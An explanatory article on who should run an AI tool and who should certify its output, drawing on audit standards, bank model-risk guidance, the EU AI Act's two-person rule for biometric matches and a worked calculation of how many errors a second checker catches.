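# Separation of duties in human oversight of AI-assisted decisions

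## The two roles: running an AI tool and answering for its output

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person both carries it out and approves it. Accountants, banks and armed forces relied on it long before artificial intelligence (AI). Organisations whose staff use AI tools must now also decide whether the person who runs a tool answers for its result or somebody else does.

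In a hypothetical audit, an auditor wants to know whether a company has recorded all its leases. Accounting rules generally require a company to show a lease as a debt on its balance sheet, so a missed lease understates its debt. The auditor uploads the company's 200 contracts to a large language model, software that generates text from patterns it learned in training, and asks for a summary of every lease clause. Within the hour, the tool returns a list of 31 contracts. The scenario is realistic. Large accounting firms such as PwC and Deloitte are adopting AI for tasks like analysing financial statements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026). The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, also includes a tool that checks contracts for leases as an illustration in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for audit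 firms.

A person, not the software, must now sign that the list is sound. *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (Hinks, 2026) reports the regulator's position that people remain accountable for audit quality. The operator runs the tool, which includes choosing which contracts to upload, writing the prompt, and accepting or editing the output. The certifier approves the output for use and answers for it. One auditor may fill both roles, but under separation of duties a colleague acts as certifier. The phrase "human in the loop", common in AI policy, does not distinguish the two roles, because the Financial Reporting Council applies it to anyone who "directs, authorises or reviews" what a system does while it runs.

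### Approving an output and validating a tool

The certifier approves a single output, such as a list drawn from 200 contracts, whereas tool validation tests whether a tool is fit for a particular use at all. A firm usually validates a tool centrally, before auditors get access, by examining its design and trying it on ordinary and awkward cases. Confusingly, the Financial Reporting Council calls this work "certification". A firm can validate a tool thoroughly without anyone having checked a particular list it produced.

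Validation and output review can partly substitute for each other. In one of the regulator's worked examples, a language model reads a company's sales contracts and picks out terms that suggest a risk of misstated revenue. Another component turns these into a score, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody checks the scoring contract by contract. The auditor only checks whether the result fits what the audit team knows about the company, watches for signs that the tool has gone wrong, and decides the doubtful points that the tool refers to a person. The regulator says that without a routine human check on each contract, the tool's performance in testing is a good proxy for its performance in use. The firm should therefore expect the error rate it accepted at validation to continue in use.

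However, a firm cannot validate in advance a prompt that the auditor operating the tool will write on the day. The Financial Reporting Council accepts that this freedom to write prompts may call for a more extensive review of the output. In the lease example, an auditor who asks a good tool for "all lease agreements" may still get a poor list, because some leases are part of contracts with other names. A warehousing agreement that gives the company sole use of a particular building can count as a lease even if the word "lease" never appears in it.

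### Where separation of duties comes from

*From pharaohs to forensic accounting*, a short history by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, describes ancient Egyptian scribes who recorded goods and their owners on bone tokens, compared the tokens with a master document and investigated any mismatch. Modern bookkeeping also divides the work, so that the employee who authorises a payment does not hold the cash or keep the ledger. Banks divide single transactions under the maker-checker rule, in which one employee enters a transfer and a second must confirm it before the money moves. The military version is the two-person rule. In an American Minuteman missile crew, two officers must turn launch keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

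These arrangements mostly guard against one person acting alone in bad faith. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* says the purpose of segregating duties is to help prevent "fraud, waste, and abuse", and the weakness it names is collusion, in which two employees agree to cheat together. Fraud shaped the design, but honest error was always of some concern. Grant Thornton's scribes were looking for mistakes as well as theft, and the Basle Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, took up internal controls partly because several banks had suffered large losses that it judged probably avoidable.

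This history matters because preventing fraud and catching mistakes require different things from the second person. A second key-holder can deter theft just by being there, because a thief who needs an accomplice may give up. An auditor who overlooks a lease does not know it, so a colleague helps only by looking at the right contract and seeing what the auditor missed. Two people can also overlook the same lease without colluding. Statisticians call errors correlated when two checkers tend to miss the same cases. The good record of second signatures against embezzlement is therefore weak evidence that a second reviewer will catch a language model's mistakes.

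### Why an organisation might split the roles

One argument for separating the roles is that the operator has an incentive to finish. An auditor with a deadline wants the lease work closed, and one who persuaded the firm to buy the tool also wants it to have worked. Both wishes make even an honest auditor quicker to accept the output as good enough.

The Australian Robodebt scheme shows how strong such pressure can become. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the European Union's own institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2016 and 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and had the power to override them, but many processed them without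 a proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

Robodebt supports the claim that incentives corrupt checking, but gives less support to the claim that a separate checker fixes the problem, because a second official under the same targets would have had the same reason to hurry. The EDPS also reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, in which participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness when they used an AI system's recommendations. Splitting the roles removes the operator's personal stake in the output, but the certifier still shares the organisation's stake unless they have different targets and a different boss.

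The other argument is about how people think. Automation bias means relying on an automated output instead of searching for evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes users who become less vigilant about both the system and the task, and who in severe cases follow the system despite contrary evidence. The operator may also be attached to the work. Someone who has spent a morning rewording prompts until the list looked right has already judged it favourably. Auditors use the term "self-review threat" for the more general danger that people judge their own earlier work too kindly.

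Attachment to one's own prompts is a stronger reason to separate the two roles than automation bias is. A new certifier has no attachment to the operator's prompts, but one who starts from the tool's list is still open to automation bias, as the operator was. How much a new certifier can add therefore depends on which errors the list contains and what the certifier gets to see.

### Kinds of error and kinds of check

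Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, the tool passes over the warehousing agreement, so the auditor never opens it and a lease stays off the balance sheet. A commission error is following a wrong output, as when the tool gives a two-year term for a ten-year lease and the auditor copies the figure into the audit file.

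A certifier who receives only the list of 31 contracts can catch the wrong term by looking up the clause. But nothing in the list shows that the warehousing agreement, one of the other 169 contracts, was wrongly left out. Somebody has to go back to the contracts to find an omission error.

The Financial Reporting Council also warns that an auditor may misread correct output. For example, a tool might summarise only the lease sections of some contracts. If the auditor takes the result for a summary of the whole contracts, nobody searches them for other obligations that the accounts should reflect. The regulator's suggested remedies include review by other members of the audit team. A second person can help even if the tool has made no mistake, provided they know what the tool was for.

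Organisations also differ in what they show the certifier. In an open check, the operator hands over the list marked "complete, 31 leases", and the certifier confirms or challenges that verdict. In a blinded check, the certifier draws up a list from the contracts without seeing the operator's, and they then compare the two. The EDPS discusses both under the name "four-eyes principle". It recommends open checks where there is time for deliberate review, as in regulatory decisions. It says blinded checks keep the first judgement from biasing the second and suit safety-critical work such as medical diagnosis.

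A certifier who never sees the operator's verdict but works from the same AI summaries is independent of the operator but just as dependent on the tool, so both will probably overlook the warehousing agreement. For the check to be blind to the tool as well, the certifier would need to read contracts without the tool's list, at least at first. The same approach can help an operator who works alone. The EDPS notes that some radiology departments encourage clinicians to form a view before the AI's recommendation appears.

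### The case against splitting

People may try less hard when someone else shares the task, which psychologists call social loafing. The operator and the colleague who checks the summaries may each skim them, trusting the other to read them carefully. The EDPS, by contrast, holds that a second reviewer strengthens accountability. The outcome probably depends largely on whether anyone could later tell who had missed the lease. Naming a single certifier makes it clear who answers for the list, but it does not stop the operator from relaxing, and only experiments can show how much effort is lost.

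A second person also knows less than the operator. The operator remembers that 14 of the contracts were poor scans, that the first prompt found 12 leases and a reworded one found 31, and that one file never loaded. None of this appears in the finished list, and any of it might make a careful reader distrust the result. Good records can pass on some of this knowledge, though doubts the operator never wrote down are harder to convey. In the Financial Reporting Council's examples, the tool cites the passage behind each finding so a reviewer can go straight to it, and the auditor records how the team used the tool.

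The UK Post Office scandal shows that people can trust a system too much even when they are removed from its daily use. Kahn and colleagues cite the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches, based on a faulty accounting system. No AI was involved, but Kahn and colleagues see automation bias in the readiness to believe in hundreds of thieves sooner than in a software fault. The sub-postmasters used the system every day, while those who trusted its figures over the sub-postmasters' word were further removed from it.

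Checking the tool's output also takes time. If reading a contract takes fifteen minutes, a certifier who reads all 200 needs 50 hours, which uses up most of the time the tool saved. Reading a random sample of 20 takes five hours, but if the tool has missed leases in four of the 200 contracts, there is about a 65 per cent chance that the sample contains none of those four. Small organisations may have no second person with the right knowledge. Where limited staff make segregation impractical, GAO expects managers to design other controls to reduce the risk.

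### What kinds of evidence bear on the choice

Probability calculations can show how many errors a second checker would catch under given assumptions, especially about how often both people miss the same case, but they can't show which assumptions hold in a real office. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of adding a checker by randomly assigning people to work alone or with someone else, though the tasks are usually short and little is at stake. Experiments on people who check their own AI-assisted work provide more direct evidence on whether the operator is a poor judge of the output. Research on organisations that appoint an enthusiast or a sceptic provides evidence on whether an assigned role can change a person's judgement.

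Hospital studies provide evidence from real working conditions. In medical imaging, later tests often reveal who had the disease, so researchers can count the cases readers missed and the false alarms. Studies of medicine checks can compare the errors a second nurse or pharmacist catches with the time the check takes. Peer review and evidence synthesis, the pooling of results from many studies, show what happens when experts judge complex documents, often with no agreed right answer. Published accounts of failures show how a wrong output got past the person who approved it, but they can't show how often this happens, because errors that a certifier catches in time seldom reach a court or a newspaper.

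## What the rules require in audit, banking and public authorities

Auditors, banks and public authorities all work under written rules about who must check whose work. These rules show what regulators and standard-setters believe will catch errors. They are weaker evidence of what does, because rule-makers seldom test one arrangement against another first, and an organisation can follow a rule without getting better at finding mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises the second problem for the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A company could use a checklist to confirm that its overseer knows that people tend to trust AI output too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button, yet still do little to reduce the risks that the Act addresses.

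Audit standards go furthest towards requiring a second person, but their rules are general and do not single out AI. US bank supervisors ask for independent scrutiny of models, but their latest guidance leaves out generative AI. The AI Act requires two people for one particular use of AI.

### From preparer to partner in an audit

Many countries outside the United States, including the UK, base their audit rules on the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. These standards apply to an AI-assisted document in the audit file as they do to any other. Auditors call the person who first produces such a document the preparer. In the lease example, the preparer is a junior auditor, who is also the operator.

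In an audit, a more experienced colleague, usually a manager, makes the first check of a team member's work. International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1), which covers how an audit firm runs itself, requires firms to have experienced team members direct, supervise and review the work of less experienced ones. A junior who runs a language model should therefore never be the last person to look at the result. The protection is weaker when the operator is senior, because the rule does not specify who reviews the most experienced person on the team. International Standard on Auditing 220 (ISA 220) even allows one partner to carry out an audit alone, in which case its rules on reviewing colleagues' work do not apply.

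Under ISA 220, the engagement partner, who leads the audit, has overall responsibility for its quality. The partner must review the documents on significant matters and significant judgements, and must decide, before dating the audit report, that the team has enough suitable evidence. The partner need not read everything, so a routine lease list may reach them as one line in a summary. The standard's explanatory material lists automation bias, along with overconfidence and groupthink, among the biases that can weaken an auditor's scepticism.

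Audits of listed companies need an engagement quality review, as do other audits where the law or the firm's own policy calls for one. Under ISQM 2, the quality reviewer must come from outside the engagement team and have the competence, time and authority for the job. A former engagement partner must wait at least two years before reviewing the same client's audit. The reviewer discusses the significant judgements with the partner, reads selected documents and considers whether they support the conclusions. The partner may not date the report until the reviewer has finished.

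In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has a similar rule, AS 1220. A reviewer from inside the firm must be a partner or hold an equivalent position, and must not make decisions for the audit team. The firm cannot let the client use the audit report until the reviewer approves its release. The reviewer must withhold approval if they learn of a significant deficiency, such as the team gathering too little evidence or reaching the wrong overall conclusion. A former engagement partner must also wait two audits before serving as the reviewer, with an exemption for small firms.

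Under both sets of rules, the quality reviewer can block the report, but the engagement partner remains responsible for the audit. An organisation can therefore give one person the power to object without making anyone else less accountable. For AI-assisted decisions, a firm worried about diluted responsibility could keep the operator's manager as certifier and let someone outside the team withhold approval.

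The chain is better at catching errors that appear in the audit file than omissions. Suppose the file records a judgement that the company will probably extend a two-year lease to ten years. The manager, the partner and the quality reviewer can each ask what supports it. But if the tool missed a warehousing agreement, the file has no record of it for them to question. The manager may open a few contracts, but the partner mostly reads documents the team has written, and ISQM 2 does not require the quality reviewer to gather evidence. People higher up the chain are therefore less likely to notice an omission, even though they have more authority to act on it.

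### The self-review threat

The Code of Ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants recognises that a self-review threat can arise whenever accountants rely on an earlier judgement or piece of work, even if it came from someone else in the same firm.

The Code mostly applies the idea to services that a firm sells to a company it also audits, as when one department values a client's property and another audits the valuation. The auditor did not make the valuation but has reasons to be lenient, since finding a serious error would embarrass the firm and might lose it a client. A colleague at the next desk who certifies a language model's lease list also has a reason to be lenient, since the firm wants the work finished whoever approves it. The Code suggests review by a suitable person from outside the team as one safeguard.

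Since a revision in 2023, the Code has required an accountant who intends to use the output of technology to decide whether that use is appropriate for the purpose. It does not require a second person every time an accountant uses software.

### The UK guidance on generative AI

The Financial Reporting Council wrote its March 2026 guidance for the central technical teams that build AI tools in audit firms. The guidance sorts the risks to audit quality into three groups.

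The first is deficient output. A language model may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. The operator can also cause the deficiency. In one of the regulator's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's internal controls one by one and then combine the results. The auditor forgets to ask about weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable. In another, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and its outdated facts affect which information the tool treats as important.

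The second risk is misuse of sound output. An auditor may treat a tool's risk assessment as a conclusion when the firm meant it only to inform the auditor's own judgement. The third is a non-compliant methodology, where the firm's instructions permit a use of AI that falls short of auditing standards, even if the tool works and the auditor follows the instructions. For example, a tool may produce a little evidence about every contract in a population, and a firm may wrongly consider this as persuasive as close testing of a sample. A colleague who reviews the output can help with the first two risks. A reviewer who works from the same instructions will miss the third, so the regulator suggests involving the firm's methodology specialists while the tool is being developed.

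Firms can mitigate deficient output in four ways: designing the tool well, validating it, training staff and governing how they use it, and having people review or oversee its work. Review means examining the final output, while oversight means intervening during the process, for example by authorising an AI agent's next step. The regulator leaves the combination to professional judgement.

The regulator therefore allows lighter review of a tool that does consistently well in testing and whose users know how to handle it. It does not insist on perfect output, because an audit is meant to make the risk of a wrong opinion acceptably low, and an imperfect tool may do that better than a more careful procedure that covers less ground. Suppose an auditor is looking for leases among 200 contracts. If the auditor reads a random sample of 20 and makes no mistakes, they will find a tenth of the leases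 on average. A tool that reads all 200 and misses one lease in ten will find nine-tenths of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the tool's advantage, because auditors also use samples to draw conclusions about the contracts they have not read.

Firms cannot validate prompts in advance when auditors write their own. A firm can respond by requiring more review or by restricting how auditors use the tool. The regulator lists circumstances that could justify a restriction, including when the tool's performance changes with small variations in the prompt and when reviewers may not reliably spot its errors. In both of the regulator's worked examples, specialists write the prompts in advance and auditors must use them. This separates duties at an earlier stage, because the auditor who wants the answer no longer writes the prompt.

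In the regulator's worked example on board minutes, a single person carries out a demanding review. Auditors read the minutes of a company's board meetings for signs of risk, and the hypothetical firm has built a tool that summarises them. The firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes and confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. It considered a more elaborate tool that might have made this unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. If the firm had dropped the reading requirement, it would have tolerated fewer errors when validating the tool. Reading the source can expose an omission error, and the auditor who ran the tool can do this check. The tool guides the auditor to the passages that deserve the most attention.

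The regulator never requires the reviewer to be someone other than the operator. In its passage on choosing reviewers, it asks for people competent to identify deficiencies, who may need specialist expertise or knowledge of the particular audit. It asks them to judge whether the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know about the company. They may do this by first forming an independent view, for example by listing the risks themselves and comparing their list with the tool's. In the board minutes example, the firm suggests a reviewer who understands the company. The regulator mentions review by "other members of the audit team" only as one way to reduce misuse.

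Under this guidance alone, the junior auditor could write the prompt, read the list and approve it. A manager becomes involved because of the seniority rule in ISQM 1. The regulator may have seen no need to repeat a rule that firms already follow, and its emphasis on competence is defensible, since a second reviewer who can't recognise a lease adds nothing. But a firm could design its AI procedure around one diligent operator and leave the manager to sign a finished document, as managers do for routine work. The guidance contains nothing that would alert the firm that the manager's review had become a formality.

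The regulator also accepts AI reviewers. It allows one language model to check another's work, and says that even the same model can meaningfully review its own earlier output if the new prompt sets different priorities. This is plausible for errors that come from an overloaded prompt, but less so for errors that come from the model's training, which a second pass may well repeat. The regulator itself notes that different models have different biases.

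### Three lines in a bank

Banks divide much of their checking between departments. They usually follow the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. In the first line are the business units that serve customers and take risks in doing so, such as a mortgage department. In the second are risk and compliance specialists, who monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and answers to the board, not to the managers whose work it inspects. The institute's 2020 revision of the model allowed organisations to blend first- and second-line roles but kept internal audit independent of management.

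When a mortgage department uses a statistical model to estimate each applicant's chance of default, a loan officer runs the model and acts on the estimate. A second-line team tests the model before the department adopts it and from time to time afterwards. Internal auditors check that the testing took place and that somebody acted on the findings. A second person may never look at an individual applicant's score. The three lines mainly separate the use of a tool from its validation, so a bank that wants a separate person to certify individual outputs has to add that step, as banks do for payments with the maker-checker rule.

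For fifteen years the main US text on such models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know as SR 11-7. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies built the guidance around "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. They said challengers need a reason to look for faults, enough technical knowledge to find them, and enough influence to make the bank respond. In their view, challengers have more reason to look for faults when they are separate from the developers and when pay and culture reward criticism.

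The agencies also explained why a bank can't rely solely on a model's users to challenge it. Users know the business and will often question a result that hurts them, but they are less likely to question one that helps them, and they tend to look only at the parts of the model that affect their own results. For example, a trading desk whose bonuses depend on the value of its holdings will soon object to a model that prices them too low, but has much less reason to examine one that prices them too high. This is why an independent validator is useful even if the traders understand the model better.

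The same reasoning applies to the operator of a language model, who does check results but concentrates on the unwelcome ones. For example, an auditor who hopes to find few complications will look hard at a list of 60 leases but may accept a list of 31.

The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC was nevertheless flexible about structure. Validators should generally be people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in whether it is found valid. But the agencies wrote that independence is "not an end in itself" and that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. Developers and users could do some of the validation if an independent party critically reviewed their work and did additional validation. The agencies were stricter about internal auditors, who were not to help assess the bank's overall framework if they had helped validate models.

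Bank staff sometimes ignore or alter individual model results because they think they know better. In one provision, the agencies asked banks to record these overrides, find out the reasons and track how well they turned out. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, suggest that the model needs revising. An audit firm could keep a similar record of the changes that certifiers make to AI output. If a certifier never changes anything, either the tool is very good or the certifier is approving output without checking it. The firm could find out which by rechecking some of the approved outputs.

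### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 text. They expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change |
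| Who validates | Generally people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the verdict | No general rule on who validates; banks should watch for conflicting incentives between development and validation groups |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

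The new text keeps effective challenge but gives less weight to how a bank is organised. The Federal Reserve says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". The agencies also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

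Supporters of the 2026 approach can point out that a separate department does little to guarantee good validation. Validators who don't understand a model may write a long report on its documentation and miss the faulty assumption, whereas a developer from another team might find it in an afternoon. People who can analyze a complex model are scarce, and a bank that puts them all in an independent unit has fewer left to build good models. A uniform structure also burdens a bank with simple operations more than it helps. The 2011 text already accommodated much of this by letting developers do some of the validation.

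The case for the older emphasis is that outsiders can observe structure much more easily than rigour. A bank examiner can see in a few minutes whether the validator reports to the head of trading. Judging whether a validation was rigorous may take weeks and the same scarce expertise that validation requires. If supervisors look only at rigour, a bank under pressure can describe a lenient review as rigorous, and nobody may find out until the model fails. The danger is greatest in good years, when favourable results make people less inclined to ask questions. The 2011 text makes a related point, calling validation an important check when economic conditions are benign.

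The two texts are closer than a comparison of single phrases suggests, since independence is expected under both but sufficient under neither. They differ mainly on what to do when rigour is hard to see. Where an outsider can easily repeat the check, the 2026 approach seems sound, because a poor review will come to light whoever carried it out. Approval of AI output is often harder to check, since a signature on the lease list looks the same whether the certifier read all 200 contracts or none. In those conditions, an organisation can at least verify that reporting lines are separate. Neither document includes data on how many model errors are found by independent validators and how many by developers, so the choice rests on supervisors' experience.

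The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI because these models are new and changing fast. A stronger reason is that some of the methods in the guidance suit them badly. A bank can compare predicted mortgage defaults with the defaults that later occur, but a language model's summary of a loan file has no later outcome to compare it with. Detailed rules written now might also lock in controls that the next generation of tools makes useless. But bank staff already use these tools, and a bank's main guidance on models does not specify who should approve their output. The Federal Reserve says only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the scope. The older text would not have helped much either, because it covered methods with quantitative output and asked only for "a rigorous control process" for the rest. Other forms of AI, such as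 a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, remain within the 2026 guidance.

### Two people for a biometric match

Public authorities in the European Union face a different kind of rule because they can harm people who never chose to deal with them. EU data protection law gives individuals a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. That right created a temptation to avoid the rule by having a nominal human reviewer sign the decision. Data protection authorities responded that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

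The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Under Article 14 (as amended to July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page), the developer must supply a system that people can oversee. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article does not require them to be different people from the system's operators, and one overseer is generally enough.

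Article 14(5) makes an exception for remote biometric identification. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page describes these systems as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A familiar example is a camera system that picks out faces in a crowd. The Commission also gives the example of software that searches a public broadcaster's archive for recordings of particular public figures.

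The recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law, make this less demanding than it sounds. In the relevant recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lawmakers justify the rule by the significant consequences a wrong match can have for the person concerned. They add that the two people may include the system's operator, that both may come from the same organisation, and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically. The rule therefore requires one person besides the operator, but that person need not be independent of the operation. The logs can also show that two people pressed a button without showing that either studied the face.

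Lawmakers also left open how separate the two verifications have to be. An authority could read "separately" as requiring a blinded check or as allowing an open one.

Because both people must confirm a match, one attentive verifier is enough to prevent action against someone the system has wrongly matched. The rule does not help when the system fails to match a wanted person, because the verifiers then have no match to review. It targets commission errors, which makes sense if lawmakers thought a wrongful stop or arrest worse than a missed identification.

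The two-person check has an exception that covers many of the settings where such an arrest might happen. The check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption needs a legal basis, so it is not automatic, and some situations could justify it, such as a search for a missing child with one officer on duty. Even so, the check still applies to a broadcaster searching its archive, while the people with the most to lose from a false match may get the least protection.

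As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14(5) of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), summarised in the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed the rule for this class of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market or in service before the new date come under the rule only if their design changes significantly, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An authority that installs a face recognition system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires a second verifier.

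In the same amendment, the European Parliament and Council softened a general duty on organisations that develop or use AI. These organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 14(5) still requires verifiers to be competent.

### Designing oversight around distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux, who analysed the draft AI Act, offers a way to decide when a second person is worth having. He classifies overseers by when they act. First-degree overseers can shape the initial decision, as when a doctor considers an AI system's diagnosis before choosing a treatment. Second-degree overseers can only correct a decision after it has been made. At Meta, the moderators who decide whether a post stays online are first-degree overseers, and the company's Oversight Board, which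 hears appeals against removals, is second-degree.

Under this scheme, the operator of a language model and a certifier who approves the output before anyone uses it are first-degree overseers, as are the two people who verify a biometric match. A regulator who inspects the audit file a year later is a second-degree overseer. An organisation can therefore separate the operator from the certifier and still have nobody who reviews their decisions afterwards, which is a serious gap if the two share a manager and a deadline.

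Laux argues that overseers at both levels can fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. His remedy comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can rely on officials partly because elections, courts and divided powers guard against officials abusing their position. Laux would apply the same distrust to the overseers of AI. Public bodies would have to justify their oversight arrangements and disclose how they work. Outside auditors would rotate, and groups rather than individuals would make some decisions. No oversight body would hold too much power, and people harmed by a decision could challenge it.

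He expects these measures to improve incentives more than competence. Rotation keeps an auditor from growing too close to a client but also removes the auditor who has learned how the system works. A group makes it harder for one self-interested member to decide the outcome, but it can amplify its members' errors as well as cancel them. Requiring a second signature may involve a similar trade-off, since a new certifier may have better incentives than the operator but know less about the contracts.

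Laux was puzzled that the draft of Article 14(5) required two people for biometrics in particular without giving a reason. He read the requirement as a guard against bad motives, because two people are nearly always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, and suggested adding a third if the aim was greater competence. The recital on wrong matches now gives a reason. His objection to the number is also weaker if either person can veto a match than if the two vote, because a veto doesn't need a majority, which two people can't form when they disagree.

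Laux's comparison with democracy has limits, because voters can remove a government, but a junior certifier who refuses to approve a partner's work may be risking a promotion. He aims his principles mainly at public institutions, for which courts and appeals already exist. A private firm would have to create a substitute, such as the authority that ISQM 2 gives to the quality reviewer.

Justification is the principle that bears most directly on these rules. Laux draws on the policy researcher Ben Green's proposal that, before adopting an algorithm, a public body should have to show, by experiment if necessary, that people can perform the oversight it assigns them. The AI Act contains no such requirement. An authority that uses face recognition will need two competent people to confirm each match, but Article 14(5) does not require it to find out how many wrong matches they let through.

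## The arithmetic of a second checker

The number of wrong outputs that two people let through depends on how often each misses an error and how often both miss the same one. In a hypothetical example, an audit firm's AI tool drafts 1,000 conclusions about a client's contracts, and 50 are wrong. A checker who misses 30 per cent of those lets 15 through.

### Errors that both checkers miss

Suppose a second checker also misses 30 per cent of the wrong conclusions. If the two checkers' misses are independent, an error that got past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second. On average, the second checker then misses 30 per cent of the remaining 15, or 4.5. In general, if two independent checkers each miss a share p of the errors, a share p² gets past both.

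Real checkers tend to find the same errors difficult. The correlation between their misses, r, runs from 0, when the misses are unrelated, to 1, when both people always miss the same errors. At that upper extreme the second checker adds nothing and the share missed by both is p, which exceeds p² by p × (1 − p). The correlation says how much of this excess is present, so the share that both miss is:

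p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, the share of errors that both checkers miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, or 9.75 of the 50 errors. The second checker still catches 70 per cent of all errors, but only 35 per cent of those the first checker missed.

Two checkers can miss the same errors even if neither copies the other. Suppose the tool's summaries leave out the decisive clause for nine of the 50 wrong conclusions, so nobody who works only from the summaries can spot those nine errors. Each checker independently misses 15 per cent of the other 41. One checker then lets about 15 errors through, and two let through about ten, including the nine. A third checker working from the summaries would catch less than one more error on average, whereas one who opened the contracts could find some of the nine.

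Shared errors are also hard to notice, because two checkers who make the same mistake agree. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two procedures for producing answers in 48 AI-written reports on Singapore's electricity demand. The procedures disagreed on five reports, and rechecking those five was enough to prove that the procedures were equally accurate. Recomputing all 48 showed that each procedure was right on only eight. Checking only the disagreements would have missed at least 35 reports that both procedures got wrong.

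Social loafing, which psychologists have measured in laboratory experiments, may also make the second checker less thorough. If the second person misses 60 per cent of errors instead of 30, and the two checkers' misses are independent, nine of the 50 errors get through. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 14.6 get through, almost as many as the 15 that one checker misses. If both people slacken and miss 60 per cent, 18 get through even when their misses are independent, which is more than one careful person working alone would miss.

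### Spending the same hours on one person

If checking a conclusion takes 15 minutes, one checker needs 250 hours for all 1,000, and two checkers who each check them all need 500 hours between them. If the two do better than the one, the extra time alone may explain the gain. To compare them at equal hours, the firm has to give the single checker 500 hours too.

Suppose this unhurried checker misses 20 per cent of errors and lets ten through. Two independent checkers would let through an average of 4.5. If the two checkers' misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would let through 9.75, about as many as the single unhurried checker. Above a correlation of roughly 0.52, the firm is better off giving one person more time.

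The value of extra time depends on why the checker missed the errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a law from search theory that says each further minute reduces the chance that an error is still undiscovered by the same proportion. If 15 minutes leave 30 per cent of errors undiscovered, another 15 leave 30 per cent of those, or 9 per cent of the total. One checker working for 30 minutes would then find the same share of errors as two independent checkers working for 15 minutes each. But the law assumes that anyone who keeps looking will eventually find the error. An auditor who doesn't know that a warehousing agreement can count as a lease won't find that lease in 30 minutes or in 60. On this reasoning, a second person is worth more than extra time for the first only if the two know or notice different things.

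Many organisations can't add the hours. The constraint in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) is that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If the firm has only 250 hours, two checkers get seven and a half minutes each per conclusion. Under the search law, each then misses about 55 per cent of errors, and if their misses are independent, about 30 per cent of errors get past both. The same 15 errors get through as with one unhurried person, and any correlation between the checkers' misses makes the result worse. Naito hasn't measured the constraint, but cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours allowed for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity.

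If the firm does pay for the extra 250 hours, two independent checkers let through 10.5 fewer errors than one, which works out to about 24 extra hours per error prevented. With a correlation of 0.5, this doubles to about 48 hours. The second check is worth having only if an error that escapes would cost the firm more to put right than the hours needed to prevent it.

### The price in false alarms

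Checkers also reject some correct conclusions. Suppose each one rejects 5 per cent of the 950 correct conclusions, and these false alarms are also independent. The firm then has to decide whether one objection is enough to stop a conclusion.

| Rule | Wrong conclusions let through | Correct conclusions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 15 | 47.5 |
| Two checkers, either may reject | 4.5 | 92.6 |
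| Two checkers, both must reject | 25.5 | 2.4 |

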